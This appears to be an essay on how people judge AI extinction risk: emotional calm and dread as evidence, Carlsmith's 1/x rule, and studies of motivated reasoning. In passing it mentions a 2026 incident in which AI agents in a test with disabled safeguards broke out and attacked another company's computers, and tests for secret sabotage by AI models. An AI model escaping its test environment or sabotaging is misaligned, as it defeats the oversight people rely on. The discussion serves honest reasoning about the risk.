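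He doubts that he is just afraid of sounding strange to other academics, because he has said things on his blog far more likely to get him into trouble. Then he retells the case for alarm in words a medieval peasant could follow. In this version, an alien being may soon be much cleverer than we are, and it might be plotting to kill us. Even if it has always been friendly and helpful, that means nothing, because it could be biding its time. Unless we can shackle it completely, we should destroy it before it destroys us.

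Put like that, it reminded Aaronson of the outlook he had been fighting all his life, that of the bullies who stuff clever children into lockers, the administrators who hold those children back, the regimes that sent intellectuals to work in the fields, and antisemites throughout history. His parents, who hadn't been planning to have children, told him they had them "in order not to give Hitler what he wanted". As a boy he fought with schools that made him do the same rote mathematics as everyone else, and with children who bullied him, until he dropped out and started college at fifteen. When he began to meet people cleverer than he was, he resolved to befriend and learn from them rather than resent them.

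Now, he writes, people are asking him to be the bully this time, and to fear a mind because it is alien and clever, though it hasn't harmed anyone. He concedes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, could list at least thirty ways in which the comparison fails. But he says that why he wasn't more terrified was "an emotional question", and that this is his "emotional answer".

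Aaronson's experience of school is a convincing explanation of his feelings. It also accounts for his remark that if there were a desperate war between humans and an alien intelligence, he doesn't yet know whose side he would be on. That remark is about loyalty, and someone who put the risk at 90% could make it too. But his history isn't evidence about whether a future AI system would plot against people, since the system would be just as safe or dangerous if he had loved school. Someone whose cleverer business partner had ruined him might find the alarmed view as natural as Aaronson finds it repellent. Aaronson's calm doesn't simply follow from a low estimate of the risk either, because he gives about a 2% chance to AI playing a central part in human extinction, and few people would board an aeroplane that had a 2% chance of crashing.

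In the same essay, Aaronson also gives arguments that a reader can assess without knowing anything about his childhood. One is that AI may arrive as tools that, like a search engine, can't plot against anyone. Another is against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so that a mind far beyond Einstein's could care only about making paperclips. He grants that such a mind is possible, but thinks it would take some effort to keep a mind's goals so separate from its intelligence. He says education has improved people's aims as well as their abilities, and credits it with helping to end slavery. He calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists. Finally, he doubts that powerful AI systems will pursue one goal at all, since ChatGPT doesn't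 clearly do so.

The last argument seems the best because it starts from how an existing system behaves, though a system with muddled goals can still do harm, as people with muddled goals do. The war is weaker evidence because the scientists on both sides were people with human upbringings, so we can infer little from their choices about a mind that came about in some other way. Aaronson himself also has a reason to recheck this example, because it is a story in which clever outsiders defeat the bullies.

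### When the feeling lags behind the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had the opposite problem. He took the arguments for alarm seriously, but at a gut level he didn't feel alarmed. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later, while working at a research institute that studied such dangers, he asked a colleague how he was supposed to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague said "whirling knives". Carlsmith could imagine a nuclear war but not this, and for some years he took his calm as a sign that he should perhaps be more sceptical of the arguments.

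In a 2023 essay, he says he now gives that calm less weight because people can be calm about things they know to be true. Nearly everyone knows that they will die, but a terminal diagnosis still comes as a shock. A young man on his way to war may agree that the trenches will be horrible and still be unprepared for them. The earlier calm is not much evidence in either case that the thing won't happen.

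Carlsmith has better evidence from watching his own reactions to AI. In April 2023, he opened a paper by researchers who had put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town, where the characters held a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulated beings were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. He learned almost nothing new about the question from the paper, so his feeling should hardly have changed.

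He worried that many people would make this mistake about AI risk as better models appeared, and he used GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, to show how. Suppose that a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

She can predict that her estimate will probably go up, because there is an 80% chance that she will move to 50%. That is rational, since the smaller chance of a big drop to 10% balances the larger chance of a modest rise. But if she can't feel much about a model that doesn't exist yet, she might mistakenly say 20% for the frightening case, which gives her an overall estimate of 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is as clever as she expected, she becomes frightened and jumps to 50%, though she has learned nothing that she hadn't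 thought likely.

Carlsmith had done something similar. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the probability of catastrophe if such AI is built, which is just under 8%. This meant that if he faced machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be all right. When he tried to imagine facing them, he expected to be much more scared than that figure implied, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

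OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. To find out whether people's estimates then jumped as Carlsmith feared, a researcher would need estimates that the same people wrote down before the release, along with how capable they expected the model to be. Even then, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the attack on Hugging Face happened the same summer and was a real reason for some people to change their minds.

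### The 1/x rule

In general, as in the GPT-6 example, your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each is. If that average were higher, you would already have a reason to raise your estimate. Carlsmith concludes that you should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that your estimate will later rise x-fold.

To see why, call your credence today *c*, and let *q* be the chance that it later reaches at least *x* times *c*. Those cases alone contribute at least *q* × *xc* to the average. The remaining cases can't contribute less than zero, because no credence is negative. Since the whole average must equal *c*:

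*q* × *xc* ≤ *c*, and so *q* ≤ 1/*x*

Paul's estimate is 0.2%, so under the rule he can have at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching Ingrid's 20%. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance that he will someday agree with her, his estimate should already be at least 2%.

The rule constrains extreme alarm just as tightly. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 0.01% chance, and can allow at most a 1% chance that this estimate will ever rise to 1%. Ingrid, who gives survival an 80% chance, is much less constrained. Paul's estimate of 99.8% is only about 1.25 times as high as hers, so she can consistently allow up to an 80% chance that she will end up agreeing with him. If she allows the full 80%, she must expect to be almost certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases.

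Within these limits, some people should expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith uses an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably find no sign, which will raise that chance to 10%, though you will still probably be fine. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely but catastrophe isn't can be in the same position. But if her estimate has risen to 50% by the time she passes the place where the sign should have been, the missing sign can't explain such a large increase.

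The rule shows when a person's estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Carlsmith warns against clinging to an old figure just to stay consistent, and would rather say "oops". He also admits that his worry varies. Some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the story of AI systems secretly coordinating a coup sounds too specific to take seriously. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts stand out at different times. If she is right, Carlsmith would do better to average his estimates over several days than to trust the one he has on any given day.

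All this assumes that the later feeling deserves some trust, and Carlsmith describes a case where it doesn't. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash far more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now to match. With AI, he tends to trust his later self, who will have seen more, and he says he should trust that self just as much if it turns out to be less afraid. He calls this a judgement call. The difference seems to be whether the fear depends on the danger, since the phobic passenger is just as frightened on flights that land safely.

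### Reading a feeling like an instrument

Dread is evidence of a danger if a person feels it more often when the danger is real than when it isn't, just as a smoke alarm is informative if it goes off more often when there is a fire. Suppose Ingrid dreads 80% of the dangers that turn out to be real and 60% of those that turn out to be false. Her dread then has a Bayes factor of 80/60, or about 1.33. If she would otherwise give a danger a 10% chance of being real, her dread should raise that to about 13%. If she felt dread equally often in both cases, her estimate should stay at 10%.

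On these numbers, Ingrid's calm would be stronger evidence than her fear. She stays calm about 20% of real dangers and 40% of false ones, so being calm would halve the odds that this danger is real and lower her estimate from 10% to about 5%.

Paul is hard to frighten. If he feels dread about only 10% of real dangers and 2% of false ones, his dread has a factor of 5 and would raise his estimate that a danger is real from 10% to about 36%. But he stays calm about 90% of real dangers and 98% of false ones, so his calm has a factor of 0.92 and lowers his estimate only to just over 9%. Both of them learn little from their usual feeling and have more reason to take notice of one that is out of character.

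Ingrid also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she is afraid because an argument convinced her, and her estimate already accounts for that argument, the fear is no reason to raise the estimate. A feeling deserves extra weight only when it responds to something the estimate has left out, as the climber's unease does before she has consciously noticed the rope.

The main difficulty is finding the percentages. Ingrid could list everything she remembers dreading and count how often she was right, but she will probably remember the dreads that came true better than the rest. Her list will also consist of things like exams, illnesses and dogs. Carlsmith's experience suggests that feelings respond strongly to how vivid a thing is, and a system that nobody has built is not vivid. Someone who can reliably tell which dogs are dangerous might therefore feel nothing about a real danger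 from AI, or feel too much if she first read about it in a frightening book.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that dread and calm are reactions to the danger. Some people stay calm because believing in the danger would be too frightening, and they could remain calm despite a great deal of evidence for it.

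## Motivated reasoning and how to tell it from honest disagreement

If Paul stays calm because the alternative would frighten him too much, psychologists would call this motivated reasoning. Such reasoning is steered, usually without the person's awareness, by a wish for a certain conclusion. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defines the motive broadly, as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". That includes the wish to get the right answer, which tends to make people think more carefully. The problem is what Kunda calls directional goals, wishes for one particular answer.

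Motivated reasoning differs from lying in that the person believes the conclusion. A salesman who privately thinks his company's AI is unsafe is lying if he tells customers it's safe, but if he has talked himself into believing it's safe, he is sincere. Motivated reasoning also differs from confirmation bias, which favours whatever a person already believes, whether or not she wants it to be true. A doctor who has settled on a grim diagnosis may overlook the signs against it without wanting the patient to be ill. Wishful thinking is motivated reasoning in which someone expects a good future because it is pleasant to expect one. But motivated reasoning can lead to gloomy conclusions too, since someone who has publicly predicted a disaster may want to be right about it.

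People mostly want what they already believe to be true, so confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are hard to separate in practice. Ingrid is a partial exception because she expects trouble from AI and would much rather be wrong. If she accepts a weak but alarming paper, confirmation bias is the likelier cause. If she accepts a weak but reassuring one, the cause is probably her wish for a good outcome. This is too simple if she also has reasons to want the alarming view to be right.

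### How people reach the conclusion they want

Kunda argues that people try to build a case for what they want to believe that would persuade a neutral observer, and believe it only if they succeed. But the wish influences which evidence they use. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember her past successes more readily than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life. She doesn't notice that she could have used what she knows to build the opposite case. Psychologists call the result an "illusion of objectivity".

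Wishes can also affect how hard people examine evidence. Suppose Paul has ten papers suggesting that a way of monitoring AI agents works, and ten equally strong papers suggesting that it doesn't. Three papers in each pile have a serious flaw that only a careful reader would find. Paul hopes the method works, so he skims the papers that support it and reads the others closely. He finds the three flaws in the opposing pile and discards those papers, leaving ten against seven. If the papers are independent and each has a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of its conclusion, the three surplus papers multiply the odds that the method works by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If he started at 50%, he would now be at 89%. If he had read both piles closely, he would have kept seven papers on each side and stayed at 50%. A colleague who checked his objections would find nothing wrong with them, because every flaw he found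 was real.

A person can also mislead himself by choosing when to stop reading. Suppose each new paper is as likely to support his view as to oppose it. If he always reads five, most of them will support his view half the time. If he stops as soon as supporting papers outnumber opposing ones, or after five if that never happens, the papers he has read will favour his view 69% of the time.

### "Can I believe it?" and "must I believe it?"

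The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the double standard as asking "Can I believe this?" about claims we like and "Must I believe this?" about claims we dislike. Almost any claim has some evidence for it, and almost any evidence has some weakness, so people can usually find a reason to accept the claims they like and reject the ones they dislike.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this with a puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. People often overlook the 7 and choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. In a typical study,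 only about 20% get the puzzle right.

Dawson and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort 44 Cornell University students into people with strong, changeable emotions and people with steadier ones. The students then read that scientists suspected that people of one type died early. They had to choose two cards to test whether everyone of that type in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. Of the 24 students who were that type themselves, 11 chose correctly (46%), compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%).

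In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes, such as "All women are bad drivers", and could pick as many cards as they liked. Those who tested an insulting claim about their own group got the answer right 52% of the time, compared with 16% for everyone else. Familiarity doesn't explain the difference, because students did no better than others when they tested a flattering claim about their own group.

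The students who disliked a conclusion reasoned better about it. People do better on this puzzle when they are given a reason to want the rule to be false, while offering them money for the right answer hardly helps. Motivated reasoning goes wrong because people apply this useful suspicion to only some claims. Dawson and colleagues add that even people who don't want to believe something generally accept it when the evidence is solid, because they then have to answer yes to "Must I believe this?"

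In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) studied how people resist arguments. In two experiments, 262 students rated arguments about gun control or affirmative action from publications by real campaign groups and political parties. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and warned that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. They still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, especially if they knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue.

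The students spent a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with. For the most knowledgeable and committed, the difference was four to seven seconds, or 25 to 50% more time. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge also asked students to write down their thoughts. They wrote far more thoughts about unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, nearly all hostile, though some students wrote only that they disliked the argument. When they could choose what to read, the students mostly chose sources on their own side. Afterwards, many held stronger views than before. The most knowledgeable students' views on affirmative action became about 27% more extreme after they rated four arguments on each side.

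*Bayesian or biased?* compared people's changes of mind with what Bayes' rule required and found little evidence that more analytic thinkers were more politically biased. Their final beliefs were also closer to the correct ones. But the study measured analytic thinking with a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, which isn't the same as knowing a lot about politics. Its result therefore doesn't flatly contradict the earlier finding that knowledge made motivated reasoning worse, which would be bad news for experts if it held generally.

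### The same behaviour without a motive

Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s made a damaging argument against research of this kind. People might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, the critics argued, rather than because they wanted to.

If a bathroom scale shows that you weigh 20 kilos, you will suspect the scale, but you won't check it if it shows roughly what you expected. This double standard is sensible, and it doesn't depend on what you would like to weigh.

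The same thing happens with research. Suppose half of all studies on monitoring AI agents are sound and always get the right answer, while the other half are so poor that their results are coin tosses. A new study reports that a certain method works. Someone who was already 90% sure that it works should think the study is probably sound:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%

Someone who gave the method only a 10% chance should replace the 0.9 with 0.1, which gives 17%. These two readers disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, though neither has a stake in the answer and both applied Bayes' rule correctly. Most of what Taber and Lodge observed could come from calculations like this, since it makes sense to look harder for a flaw in a study that probably has one. They acknowledge that, from one point of view, "skepticism" would be a fairer word than "bias".

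In this example, both readers' confidence that the method works should still rise, to 96% and 25%. That makes it harder to explain how students on opposite sides could move further apart after reading the same arguments. One possible explanation is that a reader who expects a campaign group to present its best case may take a weak argument as a sign that it has nothing better.

Honest disbelief may explain some of the improvement in the card experiments, but probably not all of it. A healthy student has good reason to doubt that everyone of her type dies early, and people do better on the puzzle when they suspect that the rule is false. But in earlier studies that suspicion improved performance only modestly, and the jump here was from 10% to 46%.

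Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, argues that the problem is worse than the critics thought. Suppose that a fair reading of what Paul knows would put some danger at 50%, but that his wish to be safe always divides his odds by three. Instead of 1 to 1, he is at 1 to 3, or 25%. Then he learns something with a Bayes factor of 3. A fair reader would move to 3 to 1, and Paul, after dividing by three, moves to 1 to 1, or 50%. Now imagine a stranger who has no wishes about the matter, but who honestly started at 25%. The same evidence takes her to 50% as well. The two will keep agreeing whatever they learn next, because it makes no difference whether the division by three comes before or after the multiplication:

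(starting odds × Bayes factor) ÷ 3 = (starting odds ÷ 3) × Bayes factor

Little calls the stranger Paul's "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". In Little's model, everyone with a motive has such an equivalent, so nobody can detect the motive by watching how people with different politics or starting beliefs respond to information. His 2025 article, *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, proves this formally, according to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a researcher who studied the brain basis of these biases before moving to AI safety.

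The essay credits Druckman and McGrath with a similar point in their 2019 work on climate change. People who reject climate research may be trying as hard as anyone to be accurate, but trust different sources. Druckman and McGrath concluded that the evidence could not distinguish this from motivated reasoning, not that motivated reasoning about the climate is rare. The difference matters for persuasion, because someone who distrusts one source may listen to another.

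So even though Paul finds fault with every alarming paper, Ingrid can't infer that he is protecting his savings. He might do the same if he had no savings and had simply started at 0.2%. But the equivalence doesn't clear him either. The essay objects to calling a process fully rational if two equally intelligent people can end up disagreeing because of what each happened to read first, which was also Cohen's worry about Oxford. Little's result shows only that Ingrid can't tell whether a wish is influencing Paul just by watching him change his mind.

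### Experiments that isolate the wish

One way to tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement is to change what people want while leaving their other beliefs alone. Merola says in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a test has to do this, and argues that no research on political parties had yet done it cleanly.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler instead asked people to judge whether a message was true. A participant first answers a factual question on a political subject with a figure that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She then gets a message saying that the true figure is higher or lower, and has to judge whether it comes from a source that always tells the truth or one that always says the opposite. Because she thought both directions equally likely, the message gives an unbiased reader no clue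 about its source, and her starting belief can't explain why she would trust it more when it suits her party. Thaler found that people did tend to trust the messages that suited them.

Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people to judge the methods of scientific studies. According to the essay on AI risk theory, people who knew that a study's results conflicted with their politics and beliefs rated its methods much lower than people who didn't know the results. Celniker and Ditto also measured participants' prior beliefs and preferences, and found that each had a separate effect. This evidence is useful but not decisive. If the questions about prior belief were imprecise, the measure of preference may have picked up some of the belief they missed. On the other hand, a wish may already have influenced the belief a person reported at the start, as with Paul's 25%, and then the study would underestimate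 the effect of preference.

According to the same essay, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) randomly assigned people to teams. They gave people a personality test and told them, falsely, that their personality matched a certain national character, which put them on "team France" or a similar team. Because the assignment was random, members of different teams should have held the same beliefs on average. Even so, people's judgements of what was misinformation leaned towards the team they had joined only minutes earlier. The effect was small but statistically very clear.

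In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) test for motivated reasoning by varying when voters learn about real endorsements of ballot proposals. Under Bayes' rule, two pieces of evidence should lead to the same final belief whichever comes first. But if Paul learns early on that his own party supports a proposal, this may give him a wish that affects how he interprets everything he reads afterwards. Learning of the endorsement at the end could not have that effect. This doesn't conflict with Little's equivalence result, which concerns a wish that divides the odds by the same amount throughout, rather than one that begins partway through.

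### Threatened electric shocks

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, came closer to controlling what people wished were true. They connected 60 people in Amsterdam to a device that gives electric shocks, and adjusted it until each person rated the pain at 7 to 9 out of 10. The participants then saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it leaned left or right. In some rounds, a left-leaning pattern meant a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right-leaning pattern did. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and they could earn money for accuracy.

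Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns and 68.6% of the threatening ones. Different starting beliefs can't easily explain this gap, because the same people saw the same kinds of pattern and only the meaning of left and right changed. In three further experiments, the threat was losing money. Across all four experiments, which included 1,114 people, accuracy averaged 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones.

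Engelmann and colleagues had a mathematical model of how this might work, in which a person shades her belief until any further comfort would cost her more than it is worth. Let *W* be how much more confidence she has in the right answer when the pattern is harmless than when it is threatening. The model gives:

*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

Here *Z* is how bad the shock is, *q* is its probability after a threatening pattern, and *σ* is how much she suffers from dread while she waits. *M* is the prize for accuracy. *λ* is how hard it is for her to fool herself, which increases as the pattern gets clearer.

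As the model predicted, people showed more wishful thinking when the evidence was less clear. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2.4 for the easiest, and harder patterns widened the gap in the other three experiments too. The model's predictions about stakes were less accurate. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but didn't significantly increase their wishful thinking. In three experiments, raising the prize for accuracy, by as much as 200 times, didn't reduce it either, though people took longer and said they were concentrating harder.

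Higher prizes did help in the fourth experiment, where people judged at their own pace whether most of the dots on a screen were red or blue, and could count them. Wishful thinking fell among those who made more effort and became more accurate. So a strong desire to be right seems to help mainly when effort brings better evidence. That is discouraging for anyone judging AI risk, because more effort can't produce a trial of a system that doesn't exist.

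The formula would predict enormous self-deception about AI if *Z* were human extinction and *M* were close to zero, but that prediction is unreliable because the experiments failed to support those two parts of the model. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, participants showed wishful thinking when they stood to lose money but were somewhat pessimistic when they stood to gain it. If this carried over to AI, the fear of dying would distort estimates more than the hope of a cure for cancer.

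### How large the effect is

The best experiments suggest that wishes influence beliefs, usually by a modest amount. The essay on AI risk theory estimates from a review of political studies that people rate congenial evidence about 8 to 16% higher than uncongenial evidence, for example 4 rather than 3.5 on a seven-point scale. That figure includes the effect of honest differences in starting belief. According to the essay, motivation probably explains a good fraction of the effect but not all of it, though this judgement rests partly on a theory of how the brain learns from rewards.

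In Engelmann and colleagues' first four experiments, the average gap is a factor of about 1.5 in the odds of a correct answer. The odds that Ingrid and Paul give to an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of about 125. Roughly eleven effects of that size, multiplied together, would be needed to produce the whole disagreement. Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effect sizes probably won't carry over to particular situations outside the laboratory, and judging stripes in a fraction of a second differs greatly from weighing arguments for years. Still, it would be rash for either Ingrid or Paul to assume that the other's wishes explain most of their disagreement.

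Motivated reasoning may also have a larger effect on judgements about AI risk than it does in the laboratory, because the evidence is ambiguous and a person has many chances to be partial. She chooses what to read, decides how closely to check it and later remembers some of it better than the rest. The essay puts the bias at each of these stages at very roughly 10% and argues that such biases multiply. If so, three stages would produce a combined bias of about 33%. But nobody has measured the combined effect, and the results on memory vary a lot. Some studies find that people remember evidence for their own view no better than other evidence, and others find that they remember opposing arguments better, perhaps because those irritate them most.

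### Turning the argument round

Ingrid and Paul can each ask whether the same argument would have satisfied them if it had supported the opposite conclusion, which nobody else can answer for them.

On its own, the question is too strict. Someone who accepts a scale that shows 70 kilos and rejects one that shows 20 would fail it, though she has done nothing wrong. It is fairer to ask about both possible results of a single test, preferably before anyone knows the result.

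Suppose Paul is waiting for the results of a test for secret sabotage by a new AI model. He thinks the testers would find nothing 80% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous. Finding nothing would then have a Bayes factor of 40/80, or 0.5, and should halve his odds that the model is dangerous. By the same figures, the testers would find sabotage 20% of the time if the model is safe and 60% of the time if it is dangerous. Finding sabotage would therefore have a Bayes factor of 60/20, or 3, and should triple his odds.

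Paul may dismiss any sabotage as a product of the artificial test. If he means that sabotage is equally likely whether the model is safe or dangerous, then a clean result is also equally likely in both cases and shouldn't reassure him. This holds whatever his starting estimate, because the calculation doesn't use it. If one result is evidence, the other must be evidence in the opposite direction, though the two factors can differ in strength, as 0.5 and 3 do.

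Ingrid can ask the same thing about the attack on Hugging Face. Would she have become less worried if the agents had stayed inside the test environment, or would she have said that a test with impossible tasks and disabled safeguards showed nothing about more capable systems? If she would have dismissed the test, she can't now count the break-out as evidence for alarm.

People can easily cheat when they answer this kind of question in their imagination, especially once they know the result. Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people judged more carefully if they expected to have to justify themselves, but only if they learned this before they saw the information. So Paul would do better to write down what each result would mean to him before the testers publish.

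For arguments he has already judged, he can use his own past objections. If he rejected an alarming study because its setting was artificial, he can check how many of the reassuring studies he accepted had artificial settings too. If any did, he should reread the reassuring studies as suspiciously as Dawson's students tested the claim that people like them die young. He doesn't have to accept the alarming study.

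## Which motives push people towards alarm or reassurance about AI

Paul doesn't need to know what he wishes were true to check whether he reads alarming and reassuring papers equally closely. But if he does know, he can recheck the judgements that the wish is most likely to have affected. His shares are only one possible source of such a wish, and Ingrid has possible sources of her own.

### Motives for staying calm

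Money is the obvious motive, and medicine offers some evidence of how it works. Elliott, Resnik and Lipworth (2025), in *Subconscious value influences on science*, cite numerous studies in which gifts and payments from drug companies influenced what doctors prescribed, even when the gifts were small and the doctors denied that money affected them. Paul has far more at stake than a small gift, so his sense that he can ignore his shares is weak evidence that he can.

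Love of the work can also make people reluctant to hear that it is dangerous. In a conversation that The New Yorker reported in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people. When someone asked why he did the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". That motive kept him working, though it hadn't persuaded him that the technology would be used safely.

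Some people want the benefits AI might bring, such as cures for diseases that are killing their relatives. Many of the people most worried about AI want them too, since they tend to like technology, and any good argument that AI is safe would let them stop objecting. Nielsen hoped and believed for decades that the worries would prove unfounded.

Finally, people don't like to seem odd. Aaronson considered this explanation for his own calm about AI and rejected it, but as late as 2018, other academics risked looking weird to colleagues if they wrote about AI causing human extinction.

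### Motives for alarm

If AI might end the world, trying to prevent that is extremely important work, and the people doing it may enjoy believing this. They also belong to a group that shares the worry, and Nielsen uses the phrase "vibe and tribe" to complain about how much that counts. Anyone who has publicly predicted disaster has a reputation to protect. Some people may also fear change or minds unlike their own. Aaronson alleges something close to this when he compares alarm about AI to the bullying of clever children.

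However, each of these motives can push towards either alarm or reassurance. Someone who owns AI shares wants the technology to be safe, but also powerful. A salary at a safety organisation depends on there being a danger. In Ingrid's office, the person who isn't worried is the odd one out. An engineer who believes she is building the most important invention in history feels as significant as Ingrid does when trying to prevent a catastrophe. So Ingrid and Paul can't work out which way they lean by counting the motives on each side.

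### "Three biases that made me believe in AI risk"

The wish for importance can push people towards alarm. Beth describes feeling this motive herself in *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can. She used to think she would be a good fit for work on AI safety. Her skills in mathematics and computer science already offered her wealth, fun, respect and power, she writes, so the only thing left to desire was "cosmic significance". AI safety work would supply it, since it might decide between a lifeless universe and a happy one. She calls this "fertile ground for motivated reasoning".

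Her second bias comes from language that treats machines as agents. A "self-driving car" sounds like a well-meaning cab driver who will think of something when the road is blocked. Beth suggests calling it a "pre-driven car", which does what its makers built it to do and fails clumsily in circumstances they didn't foresee. She had not found an argument for AI risk that still convinced her after she reworded it this way.

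The third is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay near whatever number or scale a person has in mind. People who write about the future use powers of ten to describe how much happiness could fit into the universe, but they give probabilities as percentages, and they are reluctant to write a percentage with thirty zeros after the decimal point. Beth concludes that people overestimate the probability of unlikely disasters, and therefore the value of preventing them.

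All three are good reasons for her to recheck her beliefs. But noticing a wish for significance removes only the support that wish gave her estimate. It isn't evidence that the risk is low. One reader replied that the argument from cosmic stakes had never convinced them, but that they still considered many AI safety projects top priorities because nearly every moral view counts extinction as bad.

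The translation test isn't neutral either. "Pre-driven" suggests that programmers wrote down what the car should do, which poorly describes systems that learn from examples, and it makes the machine sound as dependable as a bridge. The test also gives a different result on recent events. The July 2026 attack is still worrying when described without any words for aims or intentions: about 700 running copies of a program sent commands that broke into another company's computers, though nobody had told them to.

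Beth also says there is a good argument that AI safety work has a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of being effective, which is about the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the whole Earth. Her claim is about the work rather than the danger, which could be real even if the work is useless. Suppose Beth is 99% sure that her argument is sound, and would give safety work one chance in a thousand if it isn't. Her overall estimate should then be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that her argument is wrong.

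Under Carlsmith's 1/x rule, someone who really held a credence of 10⁻⁵⁰ could allow at most a 10⁻⁴⁸ chance of ever raising it to 1%. Beth calls her defence of the number a very rough draft, and nobody can be that sure of a rough draft. She seems to have exchanged the anchor of percentages, which make tiny probabilities look absurd, for that of exponents, which make them look easy to reach because going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵⁰ takes only one more zero.

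### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor criticised much of the AI field, arguing that people were under pressure to give short timelines (forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people). She pointed to technology executives, most of whom expected a dramatic leap within ten years. Short timelines make the danger seem more urgent, though they don't imply catastrophe.

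Readers of Taylor's essay replied that she could have made an equally persuasive case against long timelines. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had reason to play down the technology, because they feared losing their credibility and grants after another burst of hype. Many of the people arguing for short timelines worked at non-profits rather than companies, but that doesn't make them disinterested. Think tanks and universities sell advice, and a technology with great promise and great dangers increases demand for it. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure towards mainstream views, and said people could allow for both pressures, but she didn't agree that an essay on the other side would have been as convincing.

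Nobody in the discussion had measured the two pressures, so neither side could say which was stronger. The people who said in 2019 that the world was underrating AI turned out to be right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

### What surveys find

If employers' interests shape beliefs, people who work for AI companies should see less danger in AI than people who don't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57.

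The gap between industry and academia is small, and people in industry were the *least* likely of the three groups to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time, although a commercial motive would predict otherwise. The safety researchers do differ clearly from the other two groups, but there were at most about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. The least worried experts also knew least about the arguments for worry, which might explain their answers without any motive.

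A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found no difference between industry and academia. The median researcher in each group gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction. Among those who had thought a lot about the question, the median was 9%.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Academics were more sceptical of this idea than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more, may have joined because they already believed in it, or may benefit from the excitement about it. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, and 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

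Opinions on what data companies may use to train AI, which directly affects their profits, differ by employer. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

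### The toxicologists

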